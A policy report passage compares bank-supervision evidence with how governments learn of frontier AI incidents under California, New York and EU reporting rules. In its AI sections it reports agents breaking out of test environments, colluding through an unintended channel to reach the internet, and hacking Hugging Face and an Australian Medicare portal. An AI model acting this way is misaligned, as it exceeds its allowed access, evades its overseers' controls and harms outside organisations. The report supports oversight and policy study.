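The exception for recent inspections suggests that an inspection's age matters a great deal. Cole and Gunther (1995) measured this effect in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* by comparing the ratings that 9,880 banks had at the end of 1987 with the 244 failures among them between April 1988 and March 1990.

For comparison, they built a statistical model that used no confidential information. It estimated each bank's chance of failing from seven figures in its Call Report: capital, three kinds of troubled loans or repossessed property, income, securities, and large certificates of deposit. They fitted it to earlier failures and applied it to balance sheets from the end of 1987. Then they ranked the banks by each method and counted how many of the later failures were in the worst tenth. A random tenth would contain about 10 percent of those failures.

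| Age of the ratings in the sample | Banks | Failures in the worst tenth by rating | Failures in the worst tenth by public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Up to two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Up to three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Up to four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| More than four quarters | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

A small example shows what the decay would mean in practice. Suppose that 100 of a country's 10,000 banks will fail in the next two years and the regulator has enough staff to watch 1,000. If it picks the 1,000 with the worst ratings straight after examining them all, it will miss 11 of the failures. With ratings up to two quarters old it will miss 12, and with ratings up to a year old, 27. If it ignores the ratings and uses public balance sheets, it will miss 13 or 14 each time. The rating's advantage is:

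*advantage* = *failures caught using ratings* − *failures caught using public data*

In the example, the advantage is 2 banks just after the examination, 1 bank when ratings are up to two quarters old, and −13 banks when they are up to a year old.

The first four samples overlap, so the sample with ratings up to a year old also includes all the fresh ones. Year-old ratings alone would probably do worse than 73 percent. But regulators tended to return sooner to weak banks, so the banks with very old ratings were mostly ones that had looked healthy, and any failures among them surprised examiners. This makes ageing look somewhat more harmful than it is.

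The comparison also does not show that regulators could do without examiners. The public figures were so good partly because examiners had made banks admit their losses, which then appeared in the next Call Report. Cole and Gunther also point out that models like theirs need data on about 50 to 100 failures. Only 11 banks failed in 1994. When few banks fail for a decade, nobody can check whether the old formula still works.

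*Failing Banks* (2024), by the economists Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, has since shown that failures were foreseeable over a much longer period. It covers most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. Banks that failed typically had mounting losses, shrinking capital and a growing dependence on expensive funding. Simple ratios from public accounts therefore predicted failure well, even before deposit insurance, when runs were common.

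*Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), by the same economists, finds that supervisors anticipated most failures with high accuracy. Stricter supervision during the 2008 crisis made banks recognise more losses and pay out less to shareholders, and it led to quicker closures, but it also reduced lending. On this view, supervisors usually know which banks are failing, but anyone with the accounts could know this too, so what supervisors add is the power to act on it.

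Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, found that examination findings stay useful for longer. They used 49,455 full examinations from 1989 to 1995 to predict a bank's next rating, rather than whether it would fail. One model used the bank's latest public figures, and the other added the bank's previous rating. If the second model predicted better, the old rating still contained information that the newer public data lacked.

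They scored each model by the probability it had given to the rating that examiners actually assigned:

*gain* = average of [ln(*probability with the old rating*) − ln(*probability without it*)]

For examinations in 1990, the old rating typically raised the probability given to the right answer by about 25 percent when it was two quarters old (a logarithmic gain of 0.223), 17 percent when it was a year old (0.160) and 3 percent when it was seven quarters old (0.029).

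Over the whole period, old ratings stopped helping after 6 to 12 quarters. They were useful for 6 or 7 quarters in 1990 and 1991, when many banks were in trouble, and for 10 to 12 in the calmer years that followed. For banks already rated 3 or worse, they stopped helping after only 3 to 6 quarters. Hirtle and Lopez treat all these figures as upper limits, because they mark when the old information becomes worthless.

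The two studies' different estimates are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Cole and Gunther asked whether an old rating alone was better than new public data, and found that after two quarters it wasn't. Hirtle and Lopez asked whether an old rating added anything to new public data, which is an easier test to pass. Officials in a crisis can use both sources at once, so Hirtle and Lopez's longer estimate fits their situation better. But supervisory information goes out of date fastest when banks are weak and the industry is under stress, which is also when officials are most likely to need it.

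Knowledge of the whole banking system may stay useful for longer than knowledge of one bank. Peek and colleagues found that the share of assets in 5-rated banks still improved economic forecasts a year after supervisors gathered the information. A total across thousands of banks changes more slowly than the condition of any one bank, and many errors about individual banks cancel out.

These estimates also come mostly from a period when banks failed slowly, through bad loans. A rating from the previous quarter can predict that kind of failure, but not the hour when depositors will start to withdraw their money.

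### What happened when the supervisors left

Supervision helps regulators learn about banks, but it also changes how banks behave. That effect is hard to measure because regulators send more examiners to riskier banks. An office move in Arkansas in 1983 happened to provide a good test of it.

At the time, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. The regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas within months of getting approval. According to *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018), 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors. They split almost 500 thrifts, or about 250 each, while in later years a supervisor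 normally had no more than three.

The move was made mainly to be near a better airport and had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare federally chartered thrifts in those five states with thrifts elsewhere that followed the same rules and still had their supervisors. The unsupervised thrifts raised their risky property investments by about 7 percentage points of total assets relative to the others. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to inflate their reported capital. More of them later failed, and their failures cost the insurance fund more, partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer.

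The Texas oil and property boom of those years does not seem to explain the extra risk-taking, because similar commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern. The extra risk-taking also stopped about two years later, when emergency examiners arrived from other parts of the country, according to an earlier version of the paper (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017). In that version, the estimated increase in risky investments was up to 5 points instead of 7, so the exact size is uncertain.

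Thrifts had separate examiners and supervisors. The examiners worked for Washington, checked the books for technical violations and had no authority to demand changes. The supervisors worked for the regional banks, judged the quality of loans and managers, and could press a thrift's directors to change course. The mass resignation mainly removed people with judgement and influence. But the number of examinations also fell sharply and didn't recover until 1986, so the study can't separate the effects of lost information and lost pressure.

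The experiment supports continuous supervision because less supervision led to more failures, whether or not it also made officials slower to recognise them. This reason is separate from the argument about fast findings. The case was also extreme, since supervision almost disappeared just after Congress had allowed thrifts to make unfamiliar investments, so we can't infer from it what a 30 percent staff cut would do today.

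### The files on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature

In 2023 the supervisors had not left. In its April 2023 review, GAO set out the ratings that the two banks had received.

| Rating (1 is best, 5 is worst) | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 11 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank, overall | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Already closed |
| Silicon Valley Bank, liquidity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Already closed |
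| Signature, overall | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Unfinished | 5 |
| Signature, liquidity | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Unfinished | 5 |

A run destroyed Silicon Valley Bank, yet for four years examiners had given its liquidity the best possible score. They had seen part of the danger. In 2018 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco wrote that the bank's funding was concentrated and could be volatile at short notice. In 2020 they noted that its stress tests showed little about periods of 30 days or less, but they still thought it had plenty of cash.

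In 2021 the bank's growth moved it into the Federal Reserve's programme for large institutions, and it got a larger supervisory team with a liquidity specialist. That August the team found "foundational shortcomings" in how the bank tested and planned for a loss of funding, and issued six demands for repairs, two of them urgent. Before the review, the San Francisco staff had recorded that they had done only limited work on liquidity in the previous two examination cycles, partly because the Federal Reserve had paused most examinations of smaller institutions early in the pandemic.

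After that, the supervisors moved slowly. In May 2022 they gave the bank seven more months to fix one of the urgent problems. In June they cut its overall rating to 3, and in August they told it that they intended to impose an informal agreement, a confidential commitment by the bank to fix its problems. Staff in San Francisco and Washington were still working on the agreement when the bank failed seven months later. They had not finalized it because they wanted examiners to finish more work first.

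In the same August letter, the supervisors judged that the bank would have enough liquid assets even after a stress, but warned that weaknesses in its planning made this less certain. They left its score for sensitivity to market risk, which includes interest-rate risk, at 2. By the end of the year, the bank had more than $15 billion of unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, equal to 89 percent of its highest-quality capital.

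In 2019 the FDIC lowered Signature Bank's liquidity score to 3, made 18 recommendations on liquidity and told the board to improve its plans for a cash shortage. That last demand was still open when the bank failed in 2023. FDIC staff told GAO that Signature's managers would report a problem as fixed, but examiners would then test transactions and find that it wasn't.

During 2022 FDIC staff considered downgrading Signature Bank and taking enforcement action, but they planned to act only after finishing their paperwork, in the second quarter of 2023. Meanwhile, the bank's deposits fell by $17.5 billion in 2022, and its cash fell from $30 billion to $6 billion. On 11 March 2023, the day before Signature closed, the FDIC cut its overall rating from 2 to 5 and announced that it would seek a formal order.

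GAO concluded that both regulators had identified the risks but lacked urgency. Its review was preliminary, and it didn't request the examiners' detailed working papers or include the state regulators. In 2011, GAO had recommended that regulators consider triggers for mandatory action that don't depend on capital. Regulators considered the idea but didn't adopt it.

### Which failures would damage an emergency finding

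The record that people often describe as "a failure of supervision" includes three different failures. Supervisors may not know an important fact, may know it but not act, or may have information about the bank that was once correct but is now out of date.

Ignorance does the most direct damage, because officials can't use a fact that nobody collected and may not notice that it is missing. The San Francisco examiners had data on Silicon Valley Bank's depositors but did not foresee that customers would try to withdraw most of their money in two days. Over the weekend, new reports of withdrawals from other banks filled that gap.

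When supervisors know about a bank's problems but don't act, they do great harm to the bank by letting an emergency happen that they might have prevented. They do much less harm to the finding that an emergency exists, because they still have what they learned. The FDIC's unresolved complaints about Signature's liquidity planning were an embarrassment on 10 March, but they were useful the next day because they gave regulators good reason to doubt what the bank told them.

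Still, supervisors' inaction can damage a finding indirectly. A bank that never had to repair its reporting may be unable to produce good figures in a crisis. The agencies that recommend the exception also supervised the failed bank, and their own delay may look less important if they can describe the failure as part of a sudden panic. No evidence shows that this influenced the 2023 votes, but the possibility is a reason for the Treasury to have some information of its own.

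Outdated facts are dangerous because they can be mistaken for current ones. On 10 March an official who looked up Signature's rating would have found a 2, meaning satisfactory. That rating was for 2021, before the bank lost four-fifths of its cash. It was more than a year old, well past the age at which Cole and Gunther found public data more reliable. Examiners working on the bank knew the rating was out of date, but someone who saw only the number would not have known.

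This failure is also the easiest to fix if officials know how old each fact is and can get a newer one, as they did by telephone in March 2023.

A poor record of preventing failures therefore doesn't by itself show that supervisors are useless in an emergency. To prevent a failure, they must be willing to force a profitable bank to change, often years before anyone can prove them right, while to support an emergency finding they need current facts and an honest account of what they don't know.

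### Why supervision may keep failing

Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, sees a deeper problem than a few slow decisions. He argues in a 2026 article, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, that nobody has defined what supervision should achieve. Congress told the agencies to keep banks safe and sound but never specified how safe. Supervisors can't aim to remove all risk, because a bank without any could hardly lend. Because their purpose is so vague, critics can blame them at least partly for almost any bank failure.

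The growth of detailed rules has made this harder. Capital and liquidity rules now set out how much risk regulators will accept in exchange for more lending. If a bank mostly follows those rules and fails anyway, it isn't obvious what its supervisors should have done. Tarullo argues that supervisors should preserve this balance between risk and lending by finding activities that undermine the rules' limits on risk, whether or not the bank intends it.

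Tarullo doubts that the agencies can do this reliably. Banks' balance sheets are opaque, which makes it hard for senior officials to judge their own examiners' work and for Congress to judge the agencies. Agencies respond by standardising the work, which may discourage examiners from using their judgement. Supervision can then burden banks with unnecessary demands and still miss the main risk. The unfinished agreement with Silicon Valley Bank and the postponed downgrade of Signature are at least consistent with this account, since in both cases staff had identified serious problems and were still completing a process.

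The supervisory shortcomings in 2023 built up over several years, under agency heads appointed by presidents of both parties. Tarullo expects supervision to fail when leaders deliberately weaken it, but also expects periodic, significant failures under leaders who want it to be strong. He thinks small reforms would help only slightly. He suggests that artificial intelligence may eventually be the best way to ease the problems of expertise and monitoring, though he concedes this may sound fanciful.

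His argument has limits. The three large failures of 2023 are case studies, and he warns against using them to condemn supervision as a whole. Successes are also harder to see than failures, because nobody can list the banks that would have collapsed without an examiner's warning. The experience of the thrifts around Dallas is some of the best evidence on how institutions fare with little supervision, and it suggests that unreliable supervision is still much better than almost none.

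The 2026 law that requires a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress within 90 days addresses part of the monitoring problem. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC voluntarily reviewed their own supervision within two months of the 2023 failures. Under the law, a regulator must report even when the case is embarrassing. Over time, the reports could show how often supervisors didn't know about a problem, how often they knew and waited, and how often they relied on old information.

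However, the regulator will be judging itself, using confidential files that few outsiders can check. The report also comes too late to inform the emergency finding, which officials will have made about three months earlier based on what the same regulator told them.

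## What do governments now learn from frontier AI developers, and how soon?

Governments learn far less from frontier developers than bank supervisors learn from large banks, and often learn it late. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. California and the European Union have reporting laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no such law and depends on what companies choose to tell it.

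### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations as the FRONTIER Act and puts its heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

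- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), alters them or takes them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

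Catastrophic risk has nearly the same meaning as in the FRONTIER Act, including the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A theft of weights or a loss of control therefore usually counts as an incident only once someone has been hurt. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet used them, the developer would probably not have to report the theft. Only deception by a model can count as an incident before any harm occurs.

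The state's incident report form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more may file an amended report, but doesn't have to. A first report with no required update is a weak basis for a decision. Signature Bank, for example, changed its account of its own finances several times in a single weekend.

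A shorter deadline applies to incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must disclose these within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, and not necessarily to the Office of Emergency Services. The rule covers only critical safety incidents, so on a strict reading an event must meet that narrow definition before the deadline applies.

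SB 53 also requires regular reports that are more like the ones banks file. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer may set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. On the three-month schedule, the latest summary could be 91 days old when officials needed it, and the assessment behind it could be older.

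Unlike Call Reports, the summaries have no common format. SB 53 doesn't prescribe any figures or method for them. One developer might describe tests of whether its model can evade monitoring while another describes its security procedures, so nobody could rank the two.

Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. But the law defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need a report.

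This gap already mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents with the usual safeguards turned off. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Narayan (2026) recounts in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. An official who had read every public deployment report required by SB 53 might not have known that the model existed.

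The penalties are mild by banking standards. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from large developers. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A bank that knowingly files a false report can face a penalty of similar size for each day it leaves the report uncorrected.

SB 53 gives officials one source of information that the company doesn't control. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general or a federal authority. An employee could therefore reveal a problem before the company calls it an incident, though officials can't count on anyone coming forward.

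### New York

New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026. The final version moved closer to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the duties that follow are not yet in force.

The replacement text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of a critical safety incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't postpone its report by continuing to investigate after the facts are reasonably clear.

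New York also requires summaries of the risks of internal use every three months. A developer can ask for another schedule, but the state has to agree to it. California lets the developer choose the schedule.

The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that closed Signature in March 2023. Fees from developers will fund the office, which is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The department has demanded figures from a company over a weekend and found that they were wrong, and an emergency services agency is less likely to have that experience.

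DIGIT, New York State's new AI oversight office, still needs its own staff, even if colleagues in other offices have relevant experience. On 21 September 2026, the governor announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, who became deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By comparison, the New York Fed typically had about a dozen people on its team for a single large bank.

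Large developers must register with DIGIT and name a first, second and third contact for government inquiries. Bank examiners saved time in March 2023 because they already knew whom to call. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November.

DIGIT is part of the state's bank supervisor and will be able to receive reports, share them and write rules. But none of the law's ten sections deals with examinations, which are a bank supervisor's main tool. DIGIT might fill part of the gap with rules, since Wiley notes that it may require further reporting, including after an incident.

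### The European Union

The EU AI Act gives officials the most information of the three. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk when its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can learn about a large model while the developer is still training it.

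Companies must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
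- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Under the code, a company must also update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. A company that follows the code would report the theft of an unused set of weights within five days, but it would probably not report the theft to California.

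The code also gives the AI Office more regular information. Companies that sign it send the office a safety and security report by the time they release a model, and update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. It still has to comply with the Act, but can show this in other ways.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the rules on high-risk uses, which they would delay.

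The main weakness is the coverage of internal deployment. The Act's duties centre on models that companies place on the EU market, and its preamble largely excludes a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service. Officials learn from the two-week notice that a large model exists, but not what it later does inside the company.

The table sets out the main duties.

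| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved |
| California | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery | Appropriate police, safety or other authority | The incident, with no set format |
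| California | Internal use by a large developer | Every 3 months, or the developer's own reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk |
| California | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | By deployment | Public | Uses and restrictions, plus risk summaries from large developers |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | DIGIT | Same four items as California |
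| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Internal use by a large developer | Every 3 months, or an agreed schedule | DIGIT | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Operation in the state by a large developer | Before operating, then every 2 years or on a material change | DIGIT | Owners, addresses and three contacts |
| European Union | Training meets 10^25 operations, or will | 2 weeks | European Commission | Notice and supporting information |
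| European Union, under the code | Release of a model with systemic risk | By release, with updates at least every 6 months for the most capable | AI Office | Safety and security report |
| European Union | Serious incident | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | What happened, the harm, the model's role and the response |

New York also has the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger.

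### What reaches Washington

A federal official who had to certify an AI emergency would not automatically receive any of these reports. California's authorities may pass incident reports to the federal government, but they must first "strongly consider" risks to things like trade secrets and security. SB 53 has no provision for passing on the summaries of internal-use risk, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. New York's law lets DIGIT share both. Narayan suggests New York could share reports with other states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would at least create the channel before an emergency.

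Congress could also end the state reports by passing a law that pre-empts SB 53, and it has repeatedly considered doing so. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one attempt in the House in June 2026. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

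OpenAI has proposed a different approach, "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, as Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. For emergency powers, a federal law that required the same reports as the state laws and sent them to Washington would improve on the present arrangement. A federal law that only overrode the state laws would leave American officials with no AI safety reports that companies had to file.

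The federal government briefly had its own reporting rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections for the model weights, and their safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed to collect such information every quarter.

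That would have been much closer to standing information than an incident report would be, because companies would have filed whether or not anything had gone wrong. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the quarterly rule never became final. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct.

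### Voluntary channels

The US government has since relied on voluntary arrangements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists developers' partnerships with the centre among existing building blocks of a federal safety framework. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements, and in late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

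Testing models before release gives officials knowledge they can use when an emergency starts. An official who has tested a model's hacking abilities can judge a report of an attack much faster than someone who has never used the model. The testers also produce their own results, so they don't have to take the company's word for what the model can do. But each test covers one model at one moment, and officials don't learn from it how the company uses its unreleased models. The companies can also end these arrangements whenever they want.

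On 29 September 2026 the White House announced a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and the company ensures that its models don't hack other systems.
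2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The reports go no further than the board, and none of the four layers gives the government anything. The accord may still be useful in an emergency, because a company that follows it will have recent audit reports on file. But officials would have no right to see them, so the reports would count as standing information only if the company reliably shared them on request.

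The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves room for later laws or regulations. On the same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. The vice president, meanwhile, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

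The United States and China are also setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took towards it during a Chinese state visit in September 2026. A hotline could save hours if one government sees a dangerous event spreading from the other's territory. But it connects only the two governments, so if an American developer hasn't told the US government about an incident, American officials have nothing to pass on.

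### How long disclosure took in 2026

The Medicare breach is the clearest example of how soon governments learn of AI incidents in practice. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

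Counting from 30 June to 1 September, the delay was at least 63 days. Counting from 1 June to 30 September, it was at most 121. But it has two parts:

*delay* = *time for the developer to discover the incident* + *time from discovery to report*

Reporting laws limit only the delay between discovering a breach and reporting it. Under a 72-hour rule that covered the breach, the government would have learned of it months earlier if OpenAI discovered it in June, but hardly any earlier if OpenAI discovered it only in September. In the September case, the government would have needed better monitoring inside the company to learn of it sooner.

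None of the American reporting rules seems to cover this breach. It apparently caused no death or injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would count as a critical safety incident only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably had no duty to tell California, even after 15 days. The state laws also don't require a developer to notify a government whose system its model broke into.

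Other disclosures were slow too. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Cases from those months were 108 to 168 days old by then. These figures overstate the delay for cases OpenAI had published in earlier batches, and OpenAI may have told some governments privately before it told the public.

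Other developers have had incidents like OpenAI's. Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a similar incident. The companies deserve credit for publishing these cases, apparently under little legal pressure, but published cases don't show how many others the companies missed or kept to themselves.

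The cryptography case of late 2026 went better. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects online payments and private messages, and told the US government about them. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against misuse of their models.

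In this case, the government learned of a dangerous capability before anyone had used it to cause harm. Almost none of the incident rules would have led to such early notice. The government also had an agency able to understand what it learned. According to a New York Times report that Digg summarised in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

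Governments can't count on this every time. Researchers who find a flaw in a widely used code have a long tradition of warning people before they publish, and the flaw wasn't the companies' fault. A company whose own agent has broken into a government portal has to admit what its system did. That disclosure may bring lawsuits and new rules, so the company has more reason to wait until it is sure of the facts. The cryptography case also gives companies a reason to stay quiet, since the government reportedly asked the companies involved to stop work after they told it about a danger.

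### Against a three-day clock

Suppose that a government wants to certify an AI emergency within three days of the moment the developer discovers it. In March 2023 the finding came about 54 hours after the first bank closed, so three days is slightly more generous. Each reporting rule uses up part of that time before officials know anything:

| Rule or case | Days until a government knows | Left of three days |
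|---|---|---|
| 24-hour rule, California and New York | Up to 1 | 2 days |
| EU code, critical infrastructure | Up to 2 | 1 day |
| New York, other critical incidents | Up to 3 | None |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | Up to 5 | 2 days late |
| California, other critical incidents | Up to 15 | 12 days late |
| Medicare breach | 63 to 121, counted from the breach | 60 to 118 days late |

The deadlines set the latest time a company may report, and a frightened company may well call someone within the hour. If a model were visibly attacking power stations, officials wouldn't wait for a formal report. The rules matter most when a company is unsure, embarrassed or hoping to fix the problem quietly, and in those cases it will probably use the time the law allows.

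Bank officials needed only slightly more than two days, but that doesn't show that two days would be enough for an AI official. On the Friday when the first bank closed, bank officials already had balance sheets, ratings and a list of people to call. An AI official would start from a report of a few sentences about one incident. In the earlier formula, that report completes *noticing* but leaves nearly all of *collecting* and *interpreting* to do.

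If the deadline were even shorter, the first reports would often be wrong. Six hours after an agent escapes from a test, the developer may not know what the agent touched or whether copies are still running. Officials who receive many false alarms may stop reading them carefully. It would be better to require a quick first notice followed by updates. The EU code takes a similar approach, but it allows four weeks between updates, which is far too long in an emergency.

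### Why an incident report is not standing information

An incident report describes what happened, but an emergency finding depends mostly on what will happen next. Officials would need to know whether other copies of the model are running, whether rival companies' models could do the same thing, and whether the developer can shut the model down. Even a perfect account of the incident might include none of this, just as a perfect account of Silicon Valley Bank's failure would not have shown which other banks were losing deposits.

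Officials also have to decide whether to believe the report. Regulators could reject Signature's $11 billion figure because they already knew the bank's record. A government that first hears from an AI company's safety team on the day of the emergency has no such record to judge by. If the company says it has contained the agent, officials might have no better reason to doubt the claim than to accept it.

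Silence is harder still to interpret. When no report arrives, there may have been no incident, or the developer may have missed it, or it may have decided that the event didn't meet the definition. Let *q* be the probability of a serious incident in some period, and *r* the probability that the developer discovers and reports one if it occurs. Ignoring false reports, the probability that an incident has occurred even though officials have heard nothing is:

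*q*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)]

Suppose *q* is 20 percent. If developers discover and report 90 percent of incidents, silence lowers the probability to about 2 percent. If they report half, it falls only to 11 percent, and if they report a tenth, to about 18 percent. So silence is reassuring only if officials already know how well the developer monitors its own models, and they can't learn that from incident reports alone.

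Unlike incident reports, periodic information arrives even when nothing is wrong, so officials can see what a normal month looks like, ask questions without accusing anyone, and notice when an answer changes. It can also contain warnings that never become incidents. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. No incident had happened yet, so an incident rule would not have required the company to report those warnings. A bank examiner who read management's internal papers every week would have had a fair chance of seeing such a warning.

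Incident reports can still build up into standing information. After 30 of them, officials would know which kinds of failure are common, which companies discover problems quickly, and whose first accounts prove accurate. From January 2027, California must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and New York must do the same from January 2028. But both states' laws require the published information to be anonymised and combined, so it won't show how individual companies perform. The confidential reports would show this, but so far the state offices that hold them have no duty to share them with whoever would have to certify an emergency.

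## Can evaluators inside AI companies do the work of bank examiners?

Evaluators inside AI companies can do some of a bank examiner's work. In the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and concluded that its public risk report had understated how fast its models were improving. Bank examiners gather information in much the same way. But Anthropic had invited these evaluators in, and it removed most of their best evidence from the public version of their findings. In an emergency, the most important part of an examiner's job is telling the government what they know, and no law requires these evaluators to do that.

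### A supervisor with legal powers

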